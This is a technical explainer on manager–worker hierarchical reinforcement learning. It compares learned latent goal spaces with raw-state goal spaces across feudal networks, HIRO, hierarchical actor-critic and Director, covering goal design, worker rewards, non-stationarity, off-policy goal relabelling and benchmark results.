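# Learned and Raw-State Goal Spaces in Manager–Worker Reinforcement Learning

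## What does a manager tell a worker, and why does the choice of goal space matter?

Manager–worker reinforcement learning builds an agent from two policies that work at different speeds. The manager sets a short-term goal every few time steps and learns from the task reward. The worker chooses the agent's action at every step and receives reward for meeting the manager's goals. This is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks long tasks into shorter stretches of behaviour. The designer has to decide what a goal consists of. It can be a value of something the agent observes, such as the position of a robot's body. It can also be a point or a direction in a space learned by a neural network, whose axes may not correspond to anything a person could name.

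### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and improves by trial and error. In one common test, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", must walk through a maze to a target. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) uses this test to evaluate its system, HIRO, and the examples here come from that version. The *state* is the agent's situation at one time step, here the positions and velocities of the robot's body and joints, along with the target's location. An *action* is what the agent does in that step, here a set of torques on the joints. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each action, here the negative of the distance to the target. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future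 rewards, each discounted a little for every step of delay.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its current policy. A *Q-function* gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. In many methods, a separate network called the *critic* learns to estimate these values, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimated values. A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Off-policy* methods can learn from this old experience, and they usually need far fewer steps in the environment than *on-policy* methods, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience.

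The reason to use a hierarchy is to learn faster, since it does not raise the best achievable performance. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy over single actions can always represent the best behaviour, while a badly matched hierarchy can slow learning or rule that behaviour out. An ant episode of 500 steps contains 500 choices of torque, but only 50 choices of goal if the manager chooses every ten steps. Exploration then proceeds in longer coherent stretches, and credit for a success is divided among fewer manager decisions.

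### The feudal idea

The manager–worker design goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), which described a hierarchy of managers for finding a goal in a maze. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter the same way, and put a manager in charge of each region. A manager at the middle levels had five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search for the goal inside the present region. The command became part of the state of the manager one level down, which learned to carry it out by issuing its own commands. The lowest level moved the agent one square at a time.

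Dayan and Hinton built the system on two rules. Under reward hiding, a sub-manager was rewarded for following its orders, even when they were mistaken, and received nothing for disobeying, even when the result happened to satisfy the level above. Under information hiding, each level saw the maze only at its own resolution and had no access to the orders given to its superior. In a two-level system, the manager sets the goal and the worker learns how to reach it without ever seeing the task reward. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around the maze before the agent has ever found the maze's goal.

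On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method without a hierarchy, because many of its early moves did not carry out a manager's order. Later it learned much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old location, but it became efficient once it stopped. They had made little effort to tune either learner, so the pattern is more reliable than the size of the gap.

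The commands had no built-in meaning for the managers that received them. Each level only maximised its reward under the current command, so a command came to mean whatever it led the receiver to do. A manager could also give an impossible command, such as to search the wrong region, so Dayan and Hinton added a time-out.

The system learned everything except its set of commands. Its designers divided the maze by hand and acknowledged that the method depends on a plausible division of this kind. A grid is easy to divide, but the states of a walking robot with a camera are not, and the later systems differ largely in what they use instead.

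### The common scheme

Most later systems fit a form that Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a second paper of the same year. A goal map *f* turns any state into a point in the goal space, which is a list of *d* numbers. At time *t* the manager receives the state *s*ₜ and outputs a goal *g*. For the next *c* steps, the goal interval, the worker receives the current state together with *g* and picks actions. After each action the environment moves to a new state *s′*, and the worker earns

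*r*(worker) = −*D*( *f*(*s′*), *g* ),

where *D* is a measure of distance. Some systems use a similarity in its place, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which the worker learns to raise. When the *c* steps are over, the manager collects the task rewards from that stretch and chooses again.

Suppose *f* returns the robot's position on the floor, *D* is straight-line distance, and the manager has output the goal (6, 0). A step east from (0, 0) to (1, 0) earns the worker −5, while a step north to (0, 1) earns about −6.1. If the task's target lies to the north, the worker still earns more by going east, and only the manager's reward is lower as a result.

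The manager's experience consists of ordinary transitions with a goal in place of the action, so each one contains a state, a goal, a sum of task rewards and the state *c* steps later.

### One space, two parts

The goal space is both the manager's action space and the space in which the worker's progress is measured, and these two uses place conflicting demands on it.

A manager learns more easily when it has few and simple options. If goals are raw observations and the observations are images, the manager must output an entire target image. Nachum and colleagues give this as the reason full-state goals scale badly. The same difficulty arises with learned spaces. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe Director, a system whose latent states, the internal vectors that summarise what it has observed, are 1,024 numbers long. They judged that space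 too large for the manager to choose from directly. Instead, Director's manager picks one of eight symbols for each of eight slots, which gives about 17 million possible codes, and a decoder network expands the chosen code into a full-length goal.

A small goal space does not directly reward the worker for controlling anything that *f* leaves out. If the space contains only floor position, a robot on its feet and a robot on its back at the same spot earn the same reward, and the manager cannot set a goal of being upright. If the space includes the full state, the manager must set a value for every limb angle, whether or not it matters, and the worker loses reward for missing any of them. Units also affect the reward, because a plain distance weighs an error of one unit in floor position the same as an error of one unit in a joint angle. Hafner and colleagues suggest, as future work, masks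 that would let a manager specify only the currently relevant parts of the state.

A learned map could in principle settle on the right few dimensions. But according to Nachum and colleagues, a map trained together with the two policies could end up under-defined, so that some useful sub-tasks correspond to no goal.

Their paper also reinterprets a goal as a label for the behaviour it triggers. The worker turns a state and a goal into *c* steps of behaviour, so the manager chooses among behaviours when it chooses a goal. In the basic scheme, the manager gets no reward for the worker reaching the goal, so a goal can be useful even if the robot can never reach it. If a goal on the far side of a wall makes the robot run usefully up to the wall, the manager has an incentive to output it again.

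### What "latent versus raw" runs together

Comparisons of latent goals with raw-state goals tend to vary several things at once. One of these, as the names imply, is whether a network learns the goal map or a designer fixes it. A network learns it in Director and in feudal networks, which Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) built on Dayan and Hinton's idea in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. A designer fixes it in HIRO and in hierarchical actor-critic, from Levy, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*.

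The designer of a fixed map must still choose which state variables it keeps. HIRO's goals include all of the ant's positional observations, from its location to its limb angles, but omit velocities. Levy and colleagues use the whole state space as the goal space, though they set by hand how close the agent must get for a goal to count as reached. Other designers keep only a few coordinates, such as *x* and *y*. Nachum and colleagues present HIRO's goal space as generic and free of manual design, whereas Hafner and colleagues cite HIRO as an example of reliance on global *x*,*y* coordinates. Both have a point, because nobody singled out those coordinates as goals, but they were already in the observations, and an agent with only a camera on its body would not have them.

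Goals can also be absolute or relative. "Be at (6, 0)" is absolute, while "be six units further east" is relative and can be reused from many starting places. Both specify an end point. A directional goal, such as "east", has no end point, so the worker can keep making progress and never finish. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because they thought a worker could shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it could reach an arbitrary location.

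The worker's reward is a separate design choice, and it affects how strongly a good score shows that the manager helps. Dayan and Hinton hid the task reward from the lower levels. Feudal networks add it to the reward for following goals. A worker trained on both rewards may learn the task directly and make little use of the goals, and Hafner and colleagues argue that this calls the manager's benefit into question. Director's standard version rewards the worker only for following goals. Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has yet thoroughly examined how best to combine the two rewards.

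### Why old experience goes stale

Training both policies at once creates a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose a maze has a fork, with the exit a few squares to the east and a dead end to the west. Early in training, the manager outputs the goal "three squares east" at the fork. The worker can barely walk, so it goes west by mistake and is in the dead end after *c* steps. The replay buffer records that "three squares east" at the fork leads to the dead end and earns no task reward.

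A thousand episodes later the worker walks well, and the same goal at the same fork brings the agent to the exit. The old record is still in the buffer but is now wrong, and a critic that trains on it will rate the best available goal as worthless. An agent without a hierarchy doesn't have this problem, because a step east has the same effect in the maze throughout training. The manager's environment, however, includes the worker, which keeps changing. Levy and colleagues identify exploration as another cause. Workers add random noise to their actions while they learn, so even a worker that had stopped improving would respond inconsistently to the same goal.

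A learned goal map adds another source of drift. If the encoder places the square by the exit at (0.3, −0.8) this week and at (0.5, 0.1) next week, a stored goal of (0.3, −0.8) will then refer to a different place. The rewards the worker earned for approaching that goal will also no longer match the distances computed by the updated encoder. With a fixed map, the worker's old records stay valid because the distance between two observed positions does not depend on a network.

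Dayan and Hinton's managers were partly protected from this problem because they updated their estimates only when every level below had obeyed. Among later systems, HIRO relabels old experience with goals that fit what the worker did, and hierarchical actor-critic trains each manager as though the worker beneath it were already perfect. Neither Director nor feudal networks train their policies on old records. Director trains both its policies on fresh sequences generated by a learned model of the environment, and feudal networks learn on-policy.

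### Four systems compared

The table compares the four systems on these choices. It covers the two-level form of hierarchical actor-critic and the standard version of Director.

| System | Goal map | What a goal covers | Form of the goal | Worker's reward | Goal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal networks, Vezhnevets and colleagues | Learned | Latent state computed from images | Direction of change | Task reward plus cosine similarity to the goal | New goal every step, each judged over 10 steps |
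| HIRO, Nachum and colleagues | Fixed | All positional observations | Relative point | Minus the distance to the goal | Fixed number of steps |
| Hierarchical actor-critic, Levy and colleagues | Fixed | Whole state, by definition | Absolute point | −1 per step until reached, then 0 | Until reached, at most about 20 to 30 steps in the simulated-robot tasks |
| Director, Hafner and colleagues | Learned | Latent state of 1,024 numbers | Absolute point, chosen through a short code | Similarity to the goal only | 8 steps |

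## How do feudal networks set goals as directions in a learned space?

Of the four systems, only feudal networks set goals that have no end point. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed them for video games, where the agent sees only the screen. The network converts the screen into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns how to do this while it learns to play. The manager's goal is a direction in the space of latent states, and the worker earns reward when the agent's latent state moves in that direction.

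### From the screen to an action

At each time step *t*, the agent receives an image *x*ₜ. A convolutional network compresses the image into an intermediate description *z*ₜ, which the manager and the worker share. Another layer converts *z*ₜ into the manager's latent state *s*ₜ. The network and this layer together act as the goal map *f*.

The manager is a recurrent network, so it carries memory from one step to the next. It reads *s*ₜ, outputs a vector with as many entries as *s*ₜ, and scales that vector to length one. The resulting goal *g*ₜ therefore specifies only a direction.

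The manager outputs a new goal at every step, which could make the worker's instructions change abruptly. To smooth them, the network sums the last *c* goals, with *c* = 10 in the experiments. The sum is longer when the goals point in similar directions, because conflicting goals partly cancel out. A linear projection φ then compresses the sum into a vector *w*ₜ of 16 numbers.

The worker is also recurrent. It reads *z*ₜ and outputs a table *U*ₜ with one row of 16 numbers for each available action. Multiplying a row by *w*ₜ, entry by entry, and adding the results gives that action's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

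πₜ = softmax( *U*ₜ *w*ₜ ).

Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 16, with *w*ₜ equal to (2, 0), the row for "left" equal to (1, 0) and the row for "right" equal to (−1, 0). The scores are then 2 and −2, and the agent goes left with a probability of about 98%. If the manager's goals had produced (−2, 0), the agent would have gone right with the same probability, using the same table.

The projection φ has no bias term, which is a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. With a bias, training could shrink φ's other weights to zero, and the worker would then receive the same *w*ₜ regardless of the goal, making it an ordinary policy without a hierarchy. If the weights shrink to zero without a bias, *w*ₜ is also zero, so every action scores zero and the agent acts at random. Training therefore can't easily remove the manager's influence. The worker could still react strongly to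 each goal in a way unrelated to the goal's direction, so the link between its reaction and that direction has to come from the worker's reward.

### The worker's reward

At each step, the intrinsic reward compares the agent's recent movement in the latent space with the last *c* goals:

*r*ₜ(intrinsic) = (1/*c*) Σ cos( *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋ᵢ , *g*ₜ₋ᵢ ), summed over *i* = 1 to *c*.

For each goal, the formula computes the cosine of the angle between the goal and the change in the latent state since the manager output that goal. Movement in the goal's direction scores 1, movement at a right angle to it scores 0, and movement in the opposite direction scores −1. The reward is the average of these scores.

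The cosine between the goal and the latent state's move depends on the move's direction but not its length. If the goal is (1, 0) and the latent state moves by (3, 4), the move has length 5 and a component of 3 along the goal, so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A move of (0.3, 0.4) also scores 0.6, though it is a tenth as long. A move of (0.1, 0) scores 1, even though the move of (3, 4) makes thirty times as much progress in the goal's direction.

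The worker therefore gains no intrinsic reward by hurrying. Vezhnevets and colleagues accepted this partly because the same directional goal can be useful in many places. Their examples are evading an enemy and swimming up for air, each of which a single direction could trigger across much of the latent space.

The worker also receives the task reward, which encourages it to move far enough to be useful. It maximises a weighted sum of its task and intrinsic returns, *R* + α*R*(intrinsic), with α between 0 and 1. The manager and the worker can discount future rewards at different rates, so the worker can concentrate on the next few seconds of play while the manager plans over a longer period.

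### How the manager learns

One way to train the manager would be to treat its goal as an action, and make a goal more likely when a high return follows it. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead adjust the goal according to where the agent actually went. With *c* = 10, their update is

∇*g*ₜ = *A*ₜ ∇ cos( *s*ₜ₊₁₀ − *s*ₜ , *g*ₜ ).

Here *A*ₜ is the advantage, the return from step *t* onwards minus the return that the manager's critic predicted. When the advantage is positive, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved over the next ten steps, and when it is negative, the update turns the goal away from that direction.

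If the goal is again (1, 0) and the move is (3, 4), the direction of the move is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the cosine with respect to the goal is (0, 0.8). A positive advantage therefore turns the goal upwards, towards the move, and a negative one turns it downwards, away from it.

This rule changes what the manager learns when the worker doesn't follow its goal. In the earlier maze example, the manager set a goal to the east, but the worker went west into a dead end. A rule that credited the result to the goal would teach the manager to avoid east. The feudal rule instead pushes the goal away from west, because the agent went west. If the latent space represents east and west as opposite directions, the goal already points directly away from west, so it doesn't change.

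The update holds the latent states fixed when computing the gradient, even though the network produces them. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that this avoids trivial solutions. Otherwise, training could raise the cosine by reshaping the latent space until past movements lined up with past goals, without improving the agent's play. As a result, the cosine term does not directly train the encoder to give a direction the same meaning in different places or to keep every useful distinction between states, so any such structure has to come from the rest of the training.

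### The transition policy gradient

The update is more than a rule of thumb, because Vezhnevets and colleagues derive it from a standard result. Suppose the manager chooses among behaviours that each last ten steps. For every behaviour and starting state, there is some probability *p* of ending in each possible latent state. Combining the manager's choice μ with these probabilities gives a *transition policy*, which goes straight from a starting state to a distribution over end states. The policy gradient theorem, the usual formula for improving a policy's return, applies to it as it would to any other policy:

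∇π = E[ ( *R*ₜ − *V*(*s*ₜ) ) ∇ log *p*( *s*ₜ₊₁₀ | *s*ₜ, μ(*s*ₜ) ) ].

The symbol E stands for an average over experience. The formula skips the ten individual actions, but using it requires an expression for *p*. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the direction of movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. The goal is the most likely direction, and the probability falls as the angle from it grows:

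*p* ∝ exp( cos( *s*ₜ₊₁₀ − *s*ₜ , *g*ₜ ) ).

The logarithm of this expression is the cosine plus a constant that does not depend on the goal. Substituting this logarithm into the theorem gives the manager's update. If the assumption were exactly right, the update would be the true policy gradient.

The assumption that the worker moves in the goal's direction is wrong at the start of training, because an untrained worker's movements are unrelated to the goal. But the worker's intrinsic reward is based on the cosine similarity between its movement and the goal, so the assumption becomes more accurate as the worker learns to earn that reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues expect the approximation to become reasonably good over time. It could stay poor where the worker cannot follow the goal, for instance if a goal keeps pointing into a wall and the agent slides along it.

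### Why no gradient runs from the worker to the manager

Feudal networks train the manager from the task reward alone. The gradient from the worker's action choices passes back through *w*ₜ and trains the projection φ, but it stops at the manager's goal. Every part of the network is differentiable, so without this stop the gradient would also reach the manager, and the whole network could be trained as a single policy.

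Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that if the gradient did flow, the goals would lose their meaning and become "just internal latent variables of the model". Training would turn *g*ₜ into whatever vector helped the worker pick good actions. That vector would not necessarily point in the direction the latent state later moved, so rewarding the worker for following it would make no sense. Vezhnevets and colleagues also point to a known problem with options, reusable sub-policies that a higher-level policy switches between. When a system learns its options end to end, often either one option ends up doing the whole task or the higher level switches options at every step.

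A transfer experiment offers some support for keeping the manager and worker separate. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a feudal network this way, then removed the repetition, lengthened the manager's timescale by a factor of four and continued training. The transferred network did better than one trained from scratch in every game they tried, while an ordinary recurrent agent gained from the same treatment only on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that the directions the manager has learned to set remain valid when the effect of a single action changes. However, the worker's weights carried over too, so the experiment does not isolate the manager's contribution.

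### Game scores in 2017

The main baseline was a non-hierarchical agent built around an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as the feudal network. Both used the same on-policy learning algorithm. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with random settings for each method and plotted the average of the five best. The scores therefore show what each method could achieve with good tuning, but give little evidence of how reliably it would reach that performance.

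*Montezuma's Revenge* was the hardest test. The player must avoid deadly traps and fetch a key before earning any points, so random play almost never finds a reward. The LSTM agent needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, which corresponds to solving the first room, and stayed there until about 900 million. The feudal network solved the room in under 200 million observations, went on to several others and scored up to 2,600 points. However, the feudal manager used a discount of 0.999 per step and the LSTM agent used 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away kept about 61% of its value for the manager but less than 1% for the LSTM agent. This difference may explain some of the feudal network's lead.

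On the other games, both methods tried discounts of 0.99 and 0.95, which for the feudal network applied only to the manager. The results were mixed:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| *Frostbite* | Feudal network ahead of all other agents by a factor of 7 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar* | Feudal network well ahead |
| *Enduro* | Every LSTM agent failed completely |
| *Hero*, *Space Invaders* | No difference |
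| *Seaquest*, *Breakout* | LSTM agent with the 0.95 discount ahead |
| *Alien* | LSTM agent ahead |

The feudal network mostly did best in games where a player has to act long before the reward arrives. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent must accelerate and steer for some time before it scores. The hierarchy brought no advantage in *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, which seem to favour pursuing immediate rewards.

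Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested memory in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. In the water maze, the agent searches a round pool for a hidden platform that stays in the same place throughout the episode. After finding the platform once, the feudal agent circled at the platform's distance from the centre and found the platform again each time. The LSTM agent always circled at roughly the same distance, apparently without using its memory. In the other tasks, the agent had to remember which of two objects carried a reward, or pick the object it had not just seen. The feudal agent learned faster and finished with more reward on all of these tasks.

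These scores are from 2017 and compare the feudal network with the baselines of that time. The design failed on the simulated-robot tasks that Nachum, Gu and colleagues used to test HIRO. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues note that feudal methods in general depend on an informative task reward, because a manager that rarely receives reward may output goals that don't help the worker make progress.

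*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used a feudal network as a baseline in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The manager received a description of the current task, and the agent trained for 250,000 steps. It learned some easy tasks and then stalled, collecting wood in 73% of attempts but making a wooden pickaxe in only 11%. The paper's own system, whose manager is a pretrained language model that chooses goals in words, reached 92% and 47%. A language model that chose single actions, with no hierarchy, made the pickaxe in 75% of attempts, so prior knowledge from text probably explains much of the gap on that task. Training was also very short compared with 2017, when the feudal network needed close to 200 million observations to solve one room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

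### Which parts of the design mattered

Vezhnevets and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network one by one. Three changes made it much worse:

- They trained the goals end to end, with gradients from the worker and no intrinsic reward.
- They trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, which treated the goal as a continuous action drawn from a bell curve.
- They kept the design but made the goals absolute points in the latent space, and adjusted the worker's reward to match.

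A worker trained on the intrinsic reward alone did better than these three variants but worse than the full system. Since that worker had no other guide to the task, its advantage over the variants is good evidence that the goals carried useful information. Its shortfall against the full system shows that Dayan and Hinton's strict rule of hiding the task reward from the worker reduced performance here. The best value of α, the weight on the intrinsic reward, varied by game. High values went with high scores on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, while lower values worked better on some other games.

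The manager uses a *dilated* LSTM, which divides its memory into ten groups and updates one group per step. Each group therefore changes only every tenth step and can hold information for longer. When Vezhnevets and colleagues substituted an ordinary LSTM, learning collapsed. But the dilated memory alone does not explain the system's success, because an agent that had it but no manager or worker generally did worse than the plain LSTM baseline.

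Setting *c* to 1, so that each goal concerned only the next step, hurt performance less than the other changes. This is surprising because the manager is supposed to plan on a slower timescale. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that the manager still captured something useful about the environment and passed it to the worker.

A recent experiment outside reinforcement learning suggests the opposite. In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) added unit-length directional goals and a cosine term to a network that solves visual puzzles by repeatedly updating its hidden state. A slow module sets the direction, and a fast module acts as the worker, with the hidden-state updates as its actions. Setting a new goal at every update gave a training loss of 1.674, worse than the 1.640 for the same network without goals. Holding each goal for three updates lowered the loss to 1.544, and holding it for up to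 eight still helped.

Chadha concludes that goals must persist to be useful, but the evidence is fairly thin. Five repeat runs at the best setting averaged 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, about one standard deviation better than having no goals. Chadha did not repeat the runs that set a new goal at every update. On a separate set of puzzles, the loss fell only from 2.316 to 2.308.

The two results also involve different settings. In Chadha's network, the setting controls how long a goal stays in force. A feudal manager outputs a new goal at every step, and *c* controls how many steps ahead each goal is evaluated and how many goals are added together. The feudal network with *c* = 1 also retained its slow, dilated memory, which may have kept its goals fairly steady.

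### Did the learned space itself help?

The ablations cannot show whether a learned goal space works better than a raw-state one, because every variant used a learned space. Vezhnevets and colleagues did not test raw-state goals, such as target pixels, or chosen coordinates, such as the position of the player's character. Their results show that directions worked better than points in this particular latent space. The same might not hold in a fixed space, where the worker's target points would not shift as the encoder changes.

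*Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) is the nearest contemporary comparison. Its design was inspired by feudal networks, but the manager chose from a small set of goals every 100 steps. In one version, the manager picked one of 36 fixed patches of the screen, and the worker earned intrinsic reward for changing the pixels there. In the other, it picked one of 32 features that the network had learned to detect, and the worker earned intrinsic reward for changing that feature's activity. The worker also received the task reward in both versions.

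The agent with fixed patches learned faster at first. After 100 million frames, the agent with learned features generally scored higher, probably because its goals became useful only once the features had formed. This is some evidence that a learned goal space can lead to better results later, despite slower learning at first. But these goals specify what should change without giving a direction or a target value, so the result does not directly apply to feudal networks or to raw-state goals.

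On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learned-feature agent needed less than a fifth as many observations as the feudal network to reach about the same best score. Its best scores were lower than the feudal network's on *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* and *Zaxxon*. The two groups used different versions of the Atari environment, so these comparisons are rough.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues gave a standard agent without a hierarchy the task reward plus the intrinsic reward for changing learned features, and it did about as well on *Montezuma's Revenge* as their manager–worker system. In a November 2017 update, they revised their interpretation, crediting most of the benefit to the useful features the network learned from the extra reward and less to exploring with reusable skills. The non-hierarchical baselines in Vezhnevets and colleagues' work had no such extra reward, so part of the feudal network's lead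 could have the same explanation.

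## How do HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic use observed states as goals?

Feudal networks set goals in a latent space that changes during training. HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) have no goal encoder and express goals in variables the agent already observes. For a walking robot, a goal consists of positions and joint angles, and "four units east" means the same thing throughout training. Both systems also learn from old experience, so they still have to account for changes in how the worker responds to a given goal, which they do in quite different ways.

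### HIRO's relative goals

HIRO's manager outputs a goal *g*ₜ, which is a desired change in the observed state. The worker's target is therefore *s*ₜ + *g*ₜ, and it has *c* steps to get there. The manager outputs nothing new during those steps, but the robot moves, so a fixed rule adjusts the goal after each one:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + *g*ₜ − *s*ₜ₊₁.

The rule subtracts whatever movement the robot has just made, which keeps the target in the same place. The worker's reward is minus the distance that remains:

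*r*ₜ = −‖ *s*ₜ + *g*ₜ − *s*ₜ₊₁ ‖.

Suppose only floor position counts, the ant stands at (2, 3), and the manager outputs (+4, 0). The target is (6, 3). If the ant moves to (3, 3.5), the remaining goal is (3, −0.5), and the reward is minus the length of that vector, about −3.04. Standing still would have given a reward of −4, and a step west to (1, 3) would have given −5. On the next step the worker receives (3, −0.5) as its goal, where the −0.5 corrects for the ant's drift north.

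Nachum and colleagues trained both policies with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Each policy outputs a single action for each input, and training adds random noise to that action so the agent explores. The worker needs no special learning rule, because the goal is just an extra input to its policy and critic.

### Why the worker has a usable reward at once

Early in training, the task reward can discourage the correct behavior. In the maze that Nachum and colleagues used, the ant starts at (0, 0), and the test target is at (0, 16), at the other end of a U-shaped corridor. The ant must first walk east to (16, 0), which increases its straight-line distance from the target from 16 to about 22.6. The task reward is minus that distance, so it falls throughout this walk.

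The worker's reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the manager's current goal. Almost any movement changes the reward by bringing the robot a little closer to the goal or taking it a little further away, so the worker can learn even from random torques which ones move its body in which direction. It can therefore learn from a goal without reaching it, and it learns to walk even when the manager's goals are arbitrary.

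A worker with latent goals can also receive graded rewards from the start, but these come from an untrained encoder, so the reward may fall as the worker moves closer to the target in the room. Nachum and colleagues give the immediate training signal from raw-state goals as a main reason these goals did better than feudal designs in their tests.

### Fitting old goals to the present worker

The manager's old records are harder to use. HIRO corrects them by changing the stored goal. For each stretch of *c* steps, the replay buffer keeps the states, the rewards and the worker's individual actions. HIRO then looks for the goal that would make the present worker most likely to take those same actions. It gives each candidate goal *g̃* the score

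−½ Σ ‖ *a*ᵢ − μ( *s*ᵢ , *g̃*ᵢ ) ‖², summed over the *c* steps.

Here *a*ᵢ is the recorded action, and μ(*s*ᵢ, *g̃*ᵢ) is the action the current worker would take in the same state if given the candidate goal. The rule above updates the candidate goal at each step. If the exploration noise is Gaussian, the candidate with the highest score also makes the recorded actions most probable.

HIRO does not search the whole goal space. It scores ten candidates:

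- the original goal;
- the change in state that actually occurred, *s*ₜ₊*c* − *s*ₜ;
- eight random goals drawn from a bell curve centred on that change, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the width of the allowed range.

In the earlier maze example, the manager set the goal "three squares east" at a fork, and an untrained worker went west into a dead end. Suppose each action is a step of one square, so the record contains three actions of (−1, 0). Given the original goal, the present worker would output (1, 0) each time. Each action differs from the recorded one by 2, so the score is −½ × (4 + 4 + 4), or −6. Given the goal "three squares west", the worker would output the recorded actions exactly, for a score of 0. HIRO therefore replaces the east goal with the west one. In the revised record, "three squares west" leads to the dead end and earns no reward, as it would with the present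 worker.

The correction is approximate. An untrained worker may have acted in a way that no goal would lead the present worker to repeat, so even the best of the ten candidates can be a poor match. Nachum and colleagues tried several alternatives in preliminary experiments. One was importance weighting, which keeps the original goal but gives more weight to records that the present worker would be more likely to produce than the old one. This is correct on average, but the weight is a product of *c* ratios, one for each action. If the present worker were twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, that record would count 1,024 times, and a few such records could dominate training. Another alternative was to relabel each record with a goal close to the change that occurred, on the assumption that the worker roughly achieves its goals. Neither worked better than scoring the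 candidates.

### How much the correction helped

The benefit depended on the task. Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on the maze and on three other tasks with the same ant. In Ant Gather, the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Push, it must walk around a movable block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would jam the block in the way. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and cross over it. They ran each version ten times. Within ten million steps, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at the maze, 92% at Ant Push and 66% at Ant Fall. Each step lasts a tenth of a second in the simulation, so ten million steps is about 278 hours of simulated time.

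HIRO often did quite well without the correction, which clearly helped only on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Stale records therefore seem tolerable on easier tasks but a serious problem when the manager has to find a precise sequence of goals. A single policy with no hierarchy made almost no progress on any of the four tasks.

Another variant removed the problem by training the worker alone on random goals for two million steps, then freezing it before training the manager. This variant did better than HIRO on Ant Gather, which suggests that HIRO's correction does not fully solve the problem. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues explain that different stages of those tasks call for different skills, which a frozen worker can no longer learn.

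Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) rebuilt HIRO in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* and found a similar benefit from the correction. Their version also scored far higher on Ant Gather than the original. They could not identify the reason, but suggest that software versions, training settings or small differences in the code may be responsible. Because the gap is so large and unexplained, it is not safe to compare HIRO scores from different papers directly.

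### Nested levels in hierarchical actor-critic

HAC can have more than two levels. With three, the top level sets a goal for the middle level, the middle level sets one for the worker, and the worker moves the robot. Each level has at most *H* attempts to reach the goal it receives, but stops early if the agent reaches that goal or the goal of a higher level. Levy and colleagues used *H* = 10 for three-level agents in the simulated-robot tasks, so one goal from the top level could cover up to 10 goals from the middle level and 100 actions by the worker.

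HAC's goals are absolute states. Each level earns −1 for an attempt that misses its goal and 0 for one that reaches it. If the target is (6, 3) and the ant moves from (2, 3) to (3, 3.5), the worker earns −1, as it would for standing still or walking away. An untrained worker may therefore go a long time without seeing any difference in reward between good and bad actions. The top level has the same difficulty because the task only rewards the agent for reaching its final target.

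HAC solves this by rewriting its records after the fact. Levy and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-level toy robot that has *H* = 5 and must reach a yellow flag. The robot starts in state *s*₀, and the manager outputs a goal *g*₀. The worker takes five actions, misses *g*₀ and ends up in *s*₁. The manager then outputs another goal, and the process repeats until the robot ends the episode in *s*₅ without reaching the flag.

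### The two hindsight transitions

A *hindsight action transition* replaces the goal the manager chose with the state the robot reached. If the manager chose *g*₀ in state *s*₀ but the robot arrived at *s*₁, HAC stores the experience as though the manager had chosen *s*₁. In the stored transition, choosing *s*₁ leads to *s*₁, as it would with a perfect worker.

The manager's reward in this record depends only on whether *s*₁ is at the flag. It can't depend on the route, because a perfect worker might have taken a different route, which HAC can't determine. The method also teaches the manager which goals are the right distance away, since every state HAC stores as the manager's choice is one the robot reached within five actions.

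To create *hindsight goal transitions* for a level, HAC copies that level's records from the episode and replaces the original goal with a state the robot reached, so at least one record contains a success. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this technique, called Hindsight Experience Replay, in 2017 for agents with a single policy. HAC extends it to every level of the hierarchy.

For the toy robot, the records include the following:

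| Record | Starting state | Choice | Next state | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's first action, unchanged | *s*₀ | Joint torques | State after one action | *g*₀ | −1 |
| Worker's fifth action, hindsight goal | State after four actions | Joint torques | *s*₁ | *s*₁ | 0 |
| Manager's first choice, hindsight action | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₁ | Flag | −1 |
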